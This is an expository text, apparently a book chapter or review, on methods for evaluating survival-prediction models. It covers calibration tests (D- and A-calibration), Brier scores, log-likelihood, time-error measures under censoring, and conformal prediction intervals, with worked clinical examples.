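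A model can also pass at one horizon and fail at another. Haider and colleagues tested five models on up to eight medical datasets, at horizons set by the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of survival time. At the latest horizon, three models failed on every dataset, which a test at a single early horizon would have missed. The best model at the latest horizon, multi-task logistic regression (MTLR), which estimates the chance of an event in each of many time intervals, passed on four datasets.

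Testing several horizons shows more about timing than testing one. If predictions are right at one year but too low at three months, the model predicts the correct number of events for the year but places too many of them late. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes a check that covers all horizons at once by comparing the average predicted curve with the Kaplan-Meier curve, as EveryQuery's developers also did. This check is equivalent to calculating the observed-to-expected ratio at every time, and it has the same weakness as that ratio.

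### D-calibration: testing the whole curve

Haider and colleagues asked whether a patient should believe an entire predicted survival curve. Each patient has only one outcome, which is too few to check a curve, so they pool patients who have different curves. Their test, called distribution calibration or D-calibration, has four steps when every event time is known.

1. For each patient, read off the predicted survival probability at the time when the event happened, $\hat S(e_i \mid x_i)$.
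2. Sort these probabilities into ten bins of equal width, from 0–10% up to 90–100%.
3. Compare the share of patients in each bin with the expected 10%.
4. Apply a chi-square test with nine degrees of freedom. The model passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

The man discharged on 1 March has a constant hazard of 0.02 per month. If he had a heart attack in month 10, his predicted survival at that time would be 82%, so he would go into the 80–90% bin.

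The bins should be equal because, if a patient's curve is correct, 10% of such patients have the event by the time it falls to 90%, another 10% as it falls from 90% to 80%, and so on. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) explains this more generally. Applying a random time's cumulative distribution function to that time gives a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds whatever the curve's shape, so patients with different curves can be pooled.

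Now suppose the true times are exponential, meaning that hazards are constant, and a model predicts every time to be twice as long as it should be. The predicted curve is then the square root of the true one:

$$\hat S(t) = e^{-\lambda t/2} = \sqrt{S(t)}.$$

The predicted probability at the event is below $u$ when the true probability is below $u^2$, which is the case for a share $u^2$ of patients. From lowest to highest, the ten bins therefore hold 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19% of patients. With 1,000 observed events, each bin would contain about 100 patients if the predictions were calibrated, but the counts run from 10 to 190. The chi-square statistic is 330, well above the 5% cut-off of 16.9.

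So D-calibration easily detects an error that has no effect on Harrell's C. The pattern also shows the direction of the error. Events pile up in the high bins because they happen while predicted survival is still high, so the predicted times are too long. If the predicted times were too short, events would pile up in the low bins. Too many events in both the highest and lowest bins would suggest that the survival curves fall over too narrow a range of times and understate the uncertainty about timing.

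The bins show the model's error in probability rather than in months. In the example, 75% of patients have the event before their predicted median, when 50% should. This percentage is easy to report and, unlike the chi-square statistic, doesn't grow with the sample size. A P-P plot, which plots expected against observed shares, makes the same comparison at every point on the curve.

### How censored patients enter the bins

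If a patient's follow-up ends when predicted survival is 25%, the event must come later, at a probability below 25%. Haider and colleagues divide this patient among the bins that remain possible. The 20–30% bin gets 0.05/0.25, or 0.2 of a patient, because only its lower half is possible. The two lower bins get 0.1/0.25, or 0.4 each. In general, if predicted survival is $s$ when follow-up ends, and $l$ is the lower edge of the bin that contains $s$, the shares are

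$$\frac{s-l}{s} \ \text{ for that bin}, \qquad \frac{0.1}{s} \ \text{ for each lower bin}.$$

Haider and colleagues prove that the expected share in every bin is still 10% if the model is correct and censoring times are independent of event times. *A-calibration* (Simonsen and Waagepetersen, 2025) proves that it is enough for the two times to be independent among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

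The shares are correct only if the model is correct, which is what this method is meant to test. Someone censored on the first day, with predicted survival of 100%, adds a tenth of a patient to every bin. Haider and colleagues recognised that many such patients would make any model look calibrated. Adding 1,000 of them to the example with doubled times would cut the statistic from 330 to 165, and adding 20,000 would cut it to 15.7, low enough for the model to pass.

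Rare events cause the same problem even when no patients leave early. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a predicted one-year risk of 1% but a true risk of 2%, and follow-up ends for all of them after a year. The model predicts 100 events, but 200 occur, an excess of ten standard errors. All 200 go into the top bin. The other 9,800 patients have predicted survival of 99% when follow-up ends, so they are spread almost evenly across all ten bins. The top bin then holds 10.9% of patients, and each of the others holds 9.9%. The chi-square statistic is 9.2, with a p-value of about 0.4, so a model that predicts only half the events that occur passes the test. Many of the diagnoses that clinical foundation models predict are about this rare, so D-calibration alone would be a poor check for them.

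### A-calibration

Simonsen and Waagepetersen proposed A-calibration to avoid filling in missing outcomes with the model's own predictions. They leave censored patients out of the observed counts and lower the expected counts to match. The test uses each patient's predicted risk at the end of follow-up, $v_i = 1 - \hat S(t_i \mid x_i)$, where $t_i$ is the time of the event or of censoring. For each interval $I_k$ of predicted risk, it compares the number of observed events with

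$$E_k = n \int_{I_k} \frac{1-\hat H(v)}{1-v}\,dv,$$

where $\hat H(v)$ is the share of all patients, censored or not, whose value is at most $v$. Dividing by $1-v$ turns the share still under observation into the number of events that a correct model would produce there. The statistic adds up $(N_k-E_k)^2/E_k$ over the intervals, with $N_k$ the observed number of events, and has as many degrees of freedom as there are intervals. In the example of the rare event, A-calibration would set 200 observed events against about 100 expected ones, and the model would fail.

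The researchers compared the two tests in simulations with 20,000 repetitions per setting. They drew event times from a known model with four patient characteristics, then tested deliberately wrong versions of that model on 100 or 1,000 patients, up to 50% of whom were censored. A-calibration usually detected the wrong versions at least as well as the other test, and its advantage grew with censoring. With 1,000 patients, it detected one fairly large error in the shape of the curve almost every time, even when half of the patients were censored.

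D-calibration also rejected the correct model too rarely. A test at the 5% level should reject a correct model 5% of the time. With 1,000 patients, of whom 20% left at a constant rate, D-calibration rejected it only 1.7% of the time, while A-calibration stayed close to 5%. Rejecting too rarely also makes D-calibration less likely to detect wrong models.

D-calibration did a little better than A-calibration in one setting with 100 patients and light censoring, and sometimes when nobody was censored and the error was in the time scale. The paper's abstract, however, describes A-calibration's power as similar or superior in every case. If follow-up has a fixed end, as in most studies, the researchers have to set the upper limit of the intervals from the data. This worked in their simulations, but they could not justify it mathematically.

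They then applied both tests to the Rotterdam breast cancer records, which cover 2,982 patients, 57% of whom were censored. They fitted three models to 70% of the patients, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Two of the models were Weibull regressions, which assume that the hazard follows a simple mathematical curve.

| Measure | Weibull, age only | Weibull, all predictors | Random survival forest |
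|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.578 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Integrated Brier score | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.168 |
| Calibration slope at five years | 0.592 | 1.106 | 1.086 |
| A-calibration p-value | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.336 |
| D-calibration p-value | 0.341 | 0.498 | 0.702 |

A slope of 0.59 means that the age-only model exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. A-calibration rejected that model on average, while D-calibration did not reject any of the three. The averages are only a rough guide. Haider and colleagues consider it inappropriate to average p-values across repeated tests, so they pool the predictions into one test.

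### What a pass does not prove

A model can pass the D-calibration test by giving every patient the same survival curve. Haider and colleagues prove that the population's Kaplan-Meier curve passes when the sample is large enough, and in their experiments it passed on all eight datasets with a p-value of 1.000, the highest possible. Such a model has a C-index of 0.5, and a patient can't learn anything from it about her own case. If half of the women in a study have an aggressive tumour, the shared curve is too optimistic for them and too pessimistic for the others, but each bin can still hold the same number of patients.

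*Conformalized Survival Distributions* describes D-calibration as marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the whole population, not for each kind of patient. An evaluator can partly make up for this by repeating the test within groups that matter, such as patients over 80 or those from one hospital. The grouped test at one horizon instead sorts patients by predicted risk, so it can't be run on the Kaplan-Meier model, which predicts the same risk for every patient.

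The two tests sometimes disagree in practice. On records from patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, one version of the Cox model passed D-calibration but failed 1-calibration at all five horizons. On records from patients with glioblastoma, a Weibull model failed D-calibration but passed 1-calibration at two horizons.

Neither test is a proper scoring rule because, as Lillelund and colleagues explain, each returns a p-value and not a loss that a forecaster could minimise. As the Kaplan-Meier example shows, a forecaster who knew every patient's true survival curve could do no better on D-calibration than one who ignored all the patients' characteristics.

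A model may also pass only because the sample was too small. If 50 events fell into the bins in the same percentages as in the example with doubled times, the statistic would be 16.5, just under the cut-off. In *Cross-Platform External Validation of a Locked 12-Gene Prognostic Panel in Lung Adenocarcinoma*, a study of a genetic test for lung cancer, the researchers sensibly state that a non-significant result does not by itself establish calibration, and they interpret it together with the Brier score.

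Large samples have the opposite problem. No model is exactly true, so with enough patients the test will detect even a small error. Simonsen and Waagepetersen suggest a stricter cut-off, such as 1%, for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer. They also warn that p-values can rank models only on validation data with the same size, distribution and intervals, so p-values from different papers can't be compared. The choice of ten intervals is also arbitrary. Percentages in each bin, or the share of events before the predicted median, are better for comparisons.

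### The Brier score with censoring weights

Unlike these tests, the Brier score puts a number on how good the probabilities are. A patient's actual status at the horizon $t^*$ counts as 1 if she is still event-free and 0 if she is not. Patients who leave before then have no known status, so the usual version drops them and applies censoring weights to the rest:

$$\mathrm{BS}(t^*) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[t_i \le t^*,\ \delta_i=1]\;\hat S(t^*\mid x_i)^2}{\hat G(t_i)} + \frac{\mathbb{1}[t_i>t^*]\,\big(1-\hat S(t^*\mid x_i)\big)^2}{\hat G(t^*)}\right].$$

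The analyst estimates $\hat G(t)$, the probability of still being under observation at time $t$, with the Kaplan-Meier method, but counts leaving the study as the event and a relapse as censoring.

The five women whose relapses Models A and B predicted show how this works at 16 months. Only woman 4 was censored. She left at month 15, when only she and woman 5 were still being followed, so $\hat G$ is 1 before month 15 and 1/2 afterwards. Women 1, 2 and 3 relapsed before anyone left, so each has a weight of 1. Woman 4 has a weight of 0 because her status at 16 months is unknown, and woman 5 has a weight of 2 because she counts for both of them.

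The models gave only median times, so we need to assume a shape for the survival curves to calculate probabilities. If the curves are exponential, a median of $m$ months gives a survival probability of $2^{-16/m}$ at 16 months.

| Woman | Event-free at 16 months? | Weight | Model A's probability | Weighted squared error | Model B's probability | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
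| 1 | no | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0.63 | 0.397 | 0.43 | 0.182 |
| 4 | unknown | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 2 | 0.76 | 0.117 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| **Brier score** | | | | **0.165** | | **0.144** |

Lower scores are better, so Model B does better on this measure, although Model A has the higher C-index. Model A's score is worse mainly because it gave women 2 and 3 a good chance of being event-free at a time when both had already relapsed. Most of Model B's score comes from woman 5, whose doubled weight shows how much a single patient can affect the result once others have left the study.

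### Comparison with a Kaplan-Meier reference

A Brier score means little until we know what a model with no information about individual patients would get. Predicting 50% for everyone always gives 0.25. A better reference is to predict the Kaplan-Meier estimate for everyone, which for the five women is 0.4 at 16 months and scores 0.24. Model A's score is 31% lower than that, and Model B's is 40% lower. In a real evaluation, the reference curve should come from the training data, since a curve fitted to the test patients already uses their outcomes.

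Beating the reference still doesn't prove that the probabilities are right. Haider and colleagues show that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part. For groups with predicted risk $p_k$ and observed risk $o_k$,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac1n\sum_k n_k (o_k-p_k)^2 + \frac1n\sum_k n_k\, o_k(1-o_k).$$

For the hospital's five groups of 200, where the model predicted half of the true risk, the two parts are 0.043 and 0.138, for a total of 0.180. Predicting the overall risk of 30.8% for every patient gives the correct number of relapses but scores 0.213. The model scores better, despite predicting only half as many relapses as occurred, because it separates high-risk from low-risk patients so well. With corrected probabilities, it would score 0.138.

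### Averaging over horizons

The choice of horizon can decide the winner. At three months, when none of the five women had relapsed, Model A scores 0.016 and Model B 0.050, because Model A's long predicted times happen to suit a period without relapses. The integrated Brier score avoids choosing one horizon by averaging over all of them up to a limit $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{IBS} = \frac1\tau\int_0^\tau \mathrm{BS}(t)\,dt.$$

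Over the first 16 months, the integrated Brier score is 0.108 for Model A and 0.106 for Model B, compared with 0.160 for the Kaplan-Meier reference. The two models score almost the same, even though Model A's predicted medians are twice the observed times. The wide exponential curves reduce the penalty for a wrong median, and Model A's gains in the early months offset much of its later losses.

The Brier score at a single horizon depends only on whether the event came before or after that horizon, while the integrated score depends on the event time itself. If a model put all its probability on one date, each patient's squared error would be 1 between the predicted and actual dates and 0 otherwise, so the integral would equal the error in months. An integrated score of 0.108 for an ordinary survival curve, which spreads probability over many dates, can't be converted to a number of months.

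Each version of the score is proper under certain conditions. The score at a single horizon is best, on average, when the forecast equals the true probability at that horizon, provided that the weights are right and every kind of patient has some chance of remaining under observation until then. It does not assess the rest of the curve. The integrated score needs the same conditions throughout its range. The usual weights can fail if some kinds of patient leave sooner than others, as the earlier example of the 33% forecast showed.

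A model can have a good integrated score and still be poorly calibrated. On the glioblastoma records, four of the models that Haider and colleagues tested had nearly the same integrated score, but only two of them passed D-calibration. In *A Simulation Study to Compare the Predictive Performance of Survival Neural Networks*, Kantidakis, Biganzoli and colleagues (2021) compared two neural networks with a Cox model, using 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, modelled on a bone cancer trial. The methods had similar results on the C-index and on both forms of the Brier score. But when the researchers split patients into four groups and compared predicted with Kaplan-Meier survival at two and five years, the Cox model was clearly better calibrated in the datasets of 1,000 patients, except when few patients were censored. The simulated times did not come from a Cox model, so the simulation did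 not favour it.

Graf, Todd and Baksh (2025), in *Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm*, likewise report that random survival forests usually beat Cox models on the C-index, while the Cox predictions may be better calibrated. In the Rotterdam comparison, the forest came first on both the C-index and calibration. Neither method is always better calibrated, so an evaluator has to check the calibration of each.

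### The likelihood as a score

The log-likelihood, which MOTOR's developers used in training, can also serve as a score on new patients. For an observed event it uses the density $\hat f$, the predicted rate of events at that exact time, and for a censored patient it uses the predicted probability of lasting at least that long:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\delta_i \log \hat f(t_i\mid x_i) + (1-\delta_i)\log \hat S(t_i\mid x_i)\Big].$$

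With the same exponential curves, the five women's total log-likelihood is −14.9 for Model A and −13.8 for Model B, where higher is better. The difference is 1.03 before rounding, so the data are $e^{1.03}$, or about 2.8, times as likely under Model B. The total includes Woman 4, whom the Brier score at 16 months left out.

The score requires no censoring weights, and Rindt and colleagues proved that it remains proper even when the rate of loss to follow-up varies with recorded characteristics. It still covers only the follow-up period.

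The log-likelihood depends directly on when events happen, but its values are hard to interpret. Measuring time in days instead of months lowers the total by about 3.4 for each observed event, even though the predictions are the same. Only differences between models scored on the same patients and in the same units are meaningful. If a single event occurs when a model's predicted density is zero, the model's score is minus infinity. Models with stepped survival curves, such as random survival forests, have no density between the steps, so an analyst must first smooth the curves or divide time into intervals.

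The likelihood also doesn't measure how close a prediction was to the actual event time. If a model puts nearly all its probability on month 9 and the relapse comes in month 10, the likelihood may be as bad as if the relapse had come in month 30. The difference between those errors would matter greatly to a patient, and measuring it requires a score in units of time.

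## Measuring error in predicted time

The mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual event times, is the most direct test of a claim about timing. To calculate it, an evaluator must choose which single time to take from each survival curve and how to handle patients with no observed event. Either choice can change which of two models looks better. When most patients never have the event, the average error of the predicted medians is almost uninformative.

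### Why absolute error rewards the median

If every event time $e_i$ is known and $m_i$ is the predicted time, the mean absolute error for $n$ patients is

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |e_i - m_i|.$$

Suppose a patient's true chance of having the event by time $t$ is $F(t)$. Moving the prediction $m$ slightly later increases the error if the event comes before $m$, which has probability $F(m)$, and reduces it otherwise. The expected error therefore changes at the rate

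$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}|E-m| = F(m) - \big(1-F(m)\big),$$

which is zero when $F(m)=\tfrac12$, at the median. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models*, use this argument to prove that absolute error is a proper score for the median when no times are missing. They also prove that squared error rewards the mean.

For the man with a constant heart attack hazard of 0.02 per month, predicting the median of 35 months gives an expected absolute error of 35 months, and predicting the mean of 50 months gives 37. The mean does better on squared error, with a root mean squared error of 50 months compared with 52 for the median.

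Some predicted survival curves never fall to 50%, so their medians depend on how the evaluator extends them. Haider and colleagues draw a straight line from the start of the curve through its last point. For the patient whose curve stopped at 83 months with a survival probability of 65%, this line gives a median of about 119 months, while assuming a constant hazard gives 134. They also cap every median at the time when the Kaplan-Meier curve, extended in the same way, reaches zero, which is about 94 months in this dataset. The choice of rule can therefore change this patient's predicted time by 40 months.

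Accurate medians don't guarantee an accurate survival curve. If every event fell exactly on its predicted median, the time error would be zero, but every patient would have a predicted survival probability of 50% at the time of the event. All the events would then fall into one bin, and the model would fail D-calibration. Qi and colleagues also construct a model that passes a two-bin version of D-calibration but has an arbitrarily large time error.

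### Four ways to treat censored patients

The simplest treatment is to leave censored patients out and average the error over observed events only. With $t_i$ for the observed time and $\delta_i$ for the event indicator,

$$\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\,|t_i-m_i|}{\sum_i \delta_i}.$$

The definition in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* has the same sum but divides it by $N$. If $N$ counts all patients, every censored patient enters the average as a perfect prediction.

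The hinge method keeps censored patients but counts only the error that the data prove:

$$\max(t_i - m_i,\,0) \quad \text{if } \delta_i=0.$$

If a woman is still well when her follow-up ends at 15 months, the hinge error is 5 months for a predicted relapse at 10 months and zero for one at 36 months. The hinge error is never larger than the true error and is often much smaller. When many patients are censored, a model can score well by predicting late times for everybody.

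Haider and colleagues' margin method substitutes an expected event time, calculated from the Kaplan-Meier curve for patients who last at least as long:

$$e_i^{\text{margin}} = t_i + \frac{\int_{t_i}^{\infty} S_{\mathrm{KM}}(t)\,dt}{S_{\mathrm{KM}}(t_i)}.$$

This guess is less reliable for a patient who leaves on the first day than for one who leaves near the end of the curve. Each censored patient therefore gets a weight of $w_i = 1-S_{\mathrm{KM}}(t_i)$, while patients with observed events get a weight of 1. If $\tilde e_i$ is the actual event time where it is known and the substitute time elsewhere, the score is

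$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,|\tilde e_i - m_i|}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Qi and colleagues propose using a pseudo-observation as the substitute time, with the same weights. The pseudo-observation has the same formula as the pseudo-values behind smooth calibration curves, $N\hat\theta - (N-1)\hat\theta_{-i}$, but $\hat\theta$ is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve instead of a risk.

Of the five women whose relapses Models A and B predicted, only woman 4 was censored, at month 15. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.4 from month 12 to month 20, when it drops to zero. Her margin time is therefore $15 + (0.4\times5)/0.4$, or 20 months. The area under the Kaplan-Meier curve is 12.8 months for all five women and 11 without her, so her pseudo-observation is $5\times12.8-4\times11$, which is also 20 months. Qi and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when only one patient is censored.

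Model A predicted 36 months for her and Model B predicted 19, so their errors are 16 months and 1 month, each with a weight of 0.6.

| Treatment of woman 4 | Mean error, Model A | Mean error, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 11.0 months | 2.5 months |
| Hinge | 8.8 months | 2.0 months |
| Margin or pseudo-observation | 11.7 months | 2.3 months |

Model B is well ahead under all the treatments of censoring. The substitute times differ when more patients are censored. If woman 2 had also left the study, at month 8, woman 4's margin time would still be 20 months, but her pseudo-observation would be 21.3 months, later than any relapse in the data. This happens because pseudo-observations are designed to replace every patient's outcome, including known outcomes. Qi and colleagues use them only for censored patients, so the usual theory doesn't fully cover their measure.

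They also tested two methods based on censoring weights. The first divides each observed error by the probability of still being under observation, so it ignores the model's predictions for censored patients. If two models differ only for a patient censored at day 100, and one predicts death on day 5 and the other on day 90, both get the same score even though the day 5 prediction is worse by 85 days. The second method replaces each censored time with the average of all later observed event times.

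### Which predictions each treatment rewards

In the 24-month study of men with a heart attack hazard of 0.02 per month, about 38% had a heart attack before the study closed. The men who were still well at 24 months have an expected event time of 74 months. An evaluator wouldn't know this figure, but we can use it to see how the margin method performs with the right substitute time.

| Treatment of censored men | Score for predicting 11 months for everyone | Score for predicting 35 months for everyone | Best single prediction |
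|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 | 24 | 11 months |
| Hinge | 10 | 9 | 24 months |
| Margin, with weights | 28 | 30 | 18 months |
| Margin, without weights | 41 | 33 | 74 months |
| *True error, if all times were known* | *41* | *35* | *35 months* |

Leaving out the censored men removes all the late heart attacks, so a model that predicts early events for everybody easily gets the lowest error. The hinge method counts no error for any prediction beyond month 24 for the men who stayed well, so predicting the closing date scores best. With the margin method's weights, each censored man counts as 0.38 of a patient, and the early events again have the most influence on the score. Without the weights, 62% of the men have the same substitute time of 74 months, so predicting 74 months scores best. Pseudo-observations have the same drawbacks, because they use the same weights and replace a wide range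 of possible times with a single number.

In practice the substitute time would be wrong too. The Kaplan-Meier curve stops at 62%, and extending it in a straight line gives about 43 months instead of 74.

This is a hard case because the true median lies beyond the end of follow-up. If the study ran for ten years, 91% of the men would have their heart attack during follow-up, and the best single prediction under every treatment would be between 30 and 35 months. Evaluators should check that follow-up extends well past the typical predicted median before they rely on any of these measures.

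### Tests on data with known event times

To find out which way of handling censored patients comes closest to the truth, Qi and colleagues needed data in which they knew every event time. They removed all the censored patients from five clinical datasets, then hid some of the remaining event times by creating artificial censoring times in six ways. One method drew censoring times evenly over the whole period, another also ended follow-up for everyone at the median event time, and others imitated the censoring in real data. One of the 30 combinations of dataset and method was a duplicate, which left 29 test datasets.

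On each dataset they trained ten models without the hidden times, calculated the true error with them, and checked whether each measure came close to the true error and identified the three best models. They then counted how often each measure performed best overall:

| Measure | Times best, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-observation | 22 |
| Margin | 8 |
| Censored patients left out | 1 |
| Hinge | 0 |
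| Either method based on censoring weights | 0 |

The counts add up to 31 because of ties. They combine the two criteria, so they aren't the share of cases in which a measure picked the better of two models. When censoring times were spread evenly over the whole period, every measure identified the three best models in all five datasets.

The choice of error measure mattered much more when follow-up also ended at the median event time. In two of those datasets, on glioblastoma and breast cancer, a gradient boosting model had the smallest true error, and the pseudo-observation measure ranked it first in both. The measure that left out censored patients ranked it seventh and ninth out of ten, so a researcher using that measure would have rejected the best model. For deaths in hospital, the pseudo-observation measure identified only one of the three best models, but no other measure identified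 any.

Margin error was closer to the truth in three of the five datasets with exponentially distributed censoring times. Qi and colleagues recommend it for data of that kind and pseudo-observations for the rest. Both methods rely on the Kaplan-Meier curve, which ignores differences between patients, so they can make a model that also ignores those differences look more accurate than it is. On two heavily censored datasets, Haider and colleagues found that using the Kaplan-Meier curve as the prediction for every patient was competitive on margin error. It was no longer competitive when they scored only observed events.

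The experiments are also limited to test data in which everyone eventually had the event, because the researchers first removed the censored patients. In the dataset on deaths in hospital, this reduced 293,907 patients to the 6,780 who died. The results are good evidence about which measure to use when nearly everyone will have the event, but little evidence about which to use for diseases that most patients never get.

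### When most patients never have the event

Suppose a patient has a 2% risk of a disease within ten years, and the hazard is constant. The hazard is then $-\ln(0.98)/10$, or about 0.002 per year, and the median event time is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.00202} \approx 343 \text{ years}.$$

If she develops the disease in year 5, the prediction is wrong by 338 years, even though the predicted risk was exactly right. A model that doubled her predicted risk to 4% would have a median of 170 years and an error of 165, so it would look twice as accurate. Substitute times don't help, because if an evaluator extends a Kaplan-Meier curve that stands at 98% after ten years in a straight line, it reaches zero in year 500, and a patient who is still well at ten years gets a substitute time of 255 years.

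Some developers of clinical foundation models did not report the error in their predicted event times, which is partly defensible when the events are rare. Lillelund and colleagues fault MOTOR's evaluation for this omission, but many of the diagnoses it predicts are rare, and an average error in median times would have been meaningless for them. Rarity is a weaker defence for outcomes such as survival with pancreatic cancer, since many patients die within a few years. It also doesn't excuse leaving out the measures that do work for rare events.

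One of these is the probability of the event by one or more fixed horizons, which evaluators can check with calibration measures and the Brier score.

Another is the restricted mean, the average event-free time up to a limit $\tau$. With a limit of ten years, the patient with a 2% risk can expect to lose 37 days of event-free time, and with a 4% risk she would lose 73. Both figures are finite and need no assumptions about what happens after year 10. Cwiling, Perduca and Bouaziz (2023), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating Time to Event Predictions*, score restricted means by squared error with censoring weights. In its standard form, such a score is

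$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{k_i}{\hat G(\min(t_i,\tau))}\,\big(\min(t_i,\tau)-\hat\mu_i\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the predicted restricted mean and $\hat G$ the estimated probability of still being under observation. The indicator $k_i$ is 1 if the patient had the event before $\tau$ or stayed under observation until then, and 0 otherwise.

The limit needs care, because errors beyond it count for little. With a limit of 16 months and exponential survival curves for the five women, the root mean squared error is 2.9 months for Model A and 3.3 for Model B. Model A is the worse model but scores better because follow-up this short hides most of its error. Woman 5, who has double weight, relapsed at 20 months, which counts as 16. Model A's predicted median of 40 months gives her a restricted mean of 14.0 months, while Model B's median of 16 gives only 11.5.

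A third possibility is to test timing only among patients who have the event by the horizon. The prediction must then be conditional on having the event:

$$\Pr(E\le t \mid E\le\tau, x) = \frac{1-S(t\mid x)}{1-S(\tau\mid x)}.$$

For the patient with a 2% risk in ten years, the conditional median is about five years. It would be about the same if her risk were 4%, so an error in her overall risk hardly affects it. The mean absolute error of conditional medians is a sensible number of years even for a rare disease.

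The drawback is that evaluators choose the patients by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem with forecasts of disasters. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, forecasters score best by always predicting one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that sorting predictions by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. In the 24-month study, every observed heart attack came before the correct median of 35 months, so a perfect model would seem to predict every event too late.

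Conditional predictions remove this particular bias, but they don't reveal whether the model can tell who will have the event. A doctor doesn't know that in advance either. The log-likelihood shows how to keep both questions in view. For patients followed until the event or the horizon, whichever comes first, each patient's contribution splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\delta_i\log\big(1-\hat S(\tau\mid x_i)\big)+(1-\delta_i)\log \hat S(\tau\mid x_i)}_{\text{whether the event happens by }\tau} \;+\; \underbrace{\delta_i\log\frac{\hat f(t_i\mid x_i)}{1-\hat S(\tau\mid x_i)}}_{\text{when it happens}}.$$

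An evaluator who reports an error in years for the patients who had the event should also report, for all patients, the calibration of the predicted probability of having the event by the horizon. If some patients leave the study before the horizon, early events are overrepresented among those observed, so the error in years also needs censoring weights.

### How closely anyone could predict

Henderson and Keiding (2005), in *Individual survival time prediction using statistical models*, argue that human survival is so uncertain that even the best analysis can't give a patient a single predicted time that is of real use. They accept that statistical models can be useful for groups.

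In earlier work, Henderson and Jones (*Prediction in Survival Analysis*) compared the predictions of experienced physicians with those of proportional hazards models for two groups of lung cancer patients, and neither predicted well. Henderson, Jones and Stare (2001), in *Accuracy of point predictions in survival analysis*, argue that standard survival models with realistic values inherently predict poorly.

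A short calculation shows why. If each patient has a constant hazard $h$, the logarithm of the event time is $-\ln h$ plus a random term with variance $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, which no knowledge of the hazard can reduce. If the log hazard varies between patients with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the variation in log event times that a perfect model can explain is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1.64}.$$

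With $\sigma=1$, a patient one standard deviation above the average has more than seven times the hazard of a patient one standard deviation below it. Even then, a perfect model explains only 38% of the variation. With $\sigma=0.5$, it explains 13%.

The results are similar under a more lenient standard. CancerNetwork, a website for cancer specialists, describes a rule from the researcher Parkes that counts a prediction as seriously wrong only if the patient lives at least twice as long as predicted or less than half as long. By this rule, physicians are right about half the time for hospice patients. If a patient's hazard were constant and known exactly, predicting the median survival time would meet the standard 46% of the time, and no single prediction could meet it more than 47% of the time. Hospice patients don't have constant hazards, but the comparison suggests that physicians' success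 rate may reflect the unpredictability of death as much as poor judgement.

The objection is convincing as a warning about single-number predictions. In one of Haider and colleagues' datasets, which covered patients with various cancers, the best model had an average margin error of 44 months, although the longest follow-up was 84 months. They conclude that such a prediction is probably not helpful to a patient.

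Evaluators should still measure time error. It can show whether a model does better than predicting the same time for everyone. If the model produces full survival curves, evaluators can also use them to estimate how large its error should be. If the curves imply an average error of 12 months but the actual average is 30, the disease's unpredictability doesn't fully explain the error. Haider and colleagues cite Henderson and Keiding among those who prefer a whole survival distribution to a single number. A distribution can give a patient a reliable range of times even when no single date is reliable.

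### Prediction intervals

A survival curve gives an 80% prediction interval directly, from the time it falls to 90% to the time it falls to 10%. For the man with the constant hazard, the interval runs from 5 to 115 months. This range is wide, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty about when he will have a heart attack.

Evaluators judge prediction intervals by their width and by their coverage, which is the share of patients whose event falls inside the interval. Coverage alone is not enough, because an interval from zero to infinity always contains the event. If 80% intervals cover only 60% of events, the model is overconfident. Among models with the right coverage, the one with narrower intervals predicts event times more precisely.

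With exponential curves, the 50% interval runs from 0.415 times the median to twice the median. For the five women, both models' intervals contain all four observed relapses, but Model B's are about half as wide, averaging 19 months compared with 39 for Model A. Five women are far too few to judge coverage.

If a model's intervals have the wrong coverage, a method called conformal prediction can adjust them. A common version works like this when every event time is known:

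1. Fit the model on one group of patients, then predict intervals for a second group, the calibration patients.
2. Record how far each calibration patient's event fell outside the interval, with a negative distance if it fell inside.
3. Sort the $n$ distances and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage. With 99 patients and a target of 80%, this is the 80th smallest.
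4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance, or inwards if it is negative.

If a new patient comes from the same population, their event then falls inside the interval at least 80% of the time, no matter how poor the model is. Like D-calibration, this guarantee holds only on average over that population.

Censoring interferes with the second step, although an evaluator doesn't always need the exact event time. Take the man's interval of 5 to 115 months. A heart attack in month 3 settles that the interval missed, and one in month 40 settles that it succeeded. If he is still well at month 115, it missed. Only if he leaves the study before any of these does the question stay open. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) calls the moment when the answer becomes known the coverage determining time. If $V_i$ is that moment, $q_i$ is 1 for patients observed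 until then and 0 for others, and $b_i$ is 1 if the interval succeeded, the weighted estimate of coverage is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{q_i\,b_i}{\hat G(V_i)}.$$

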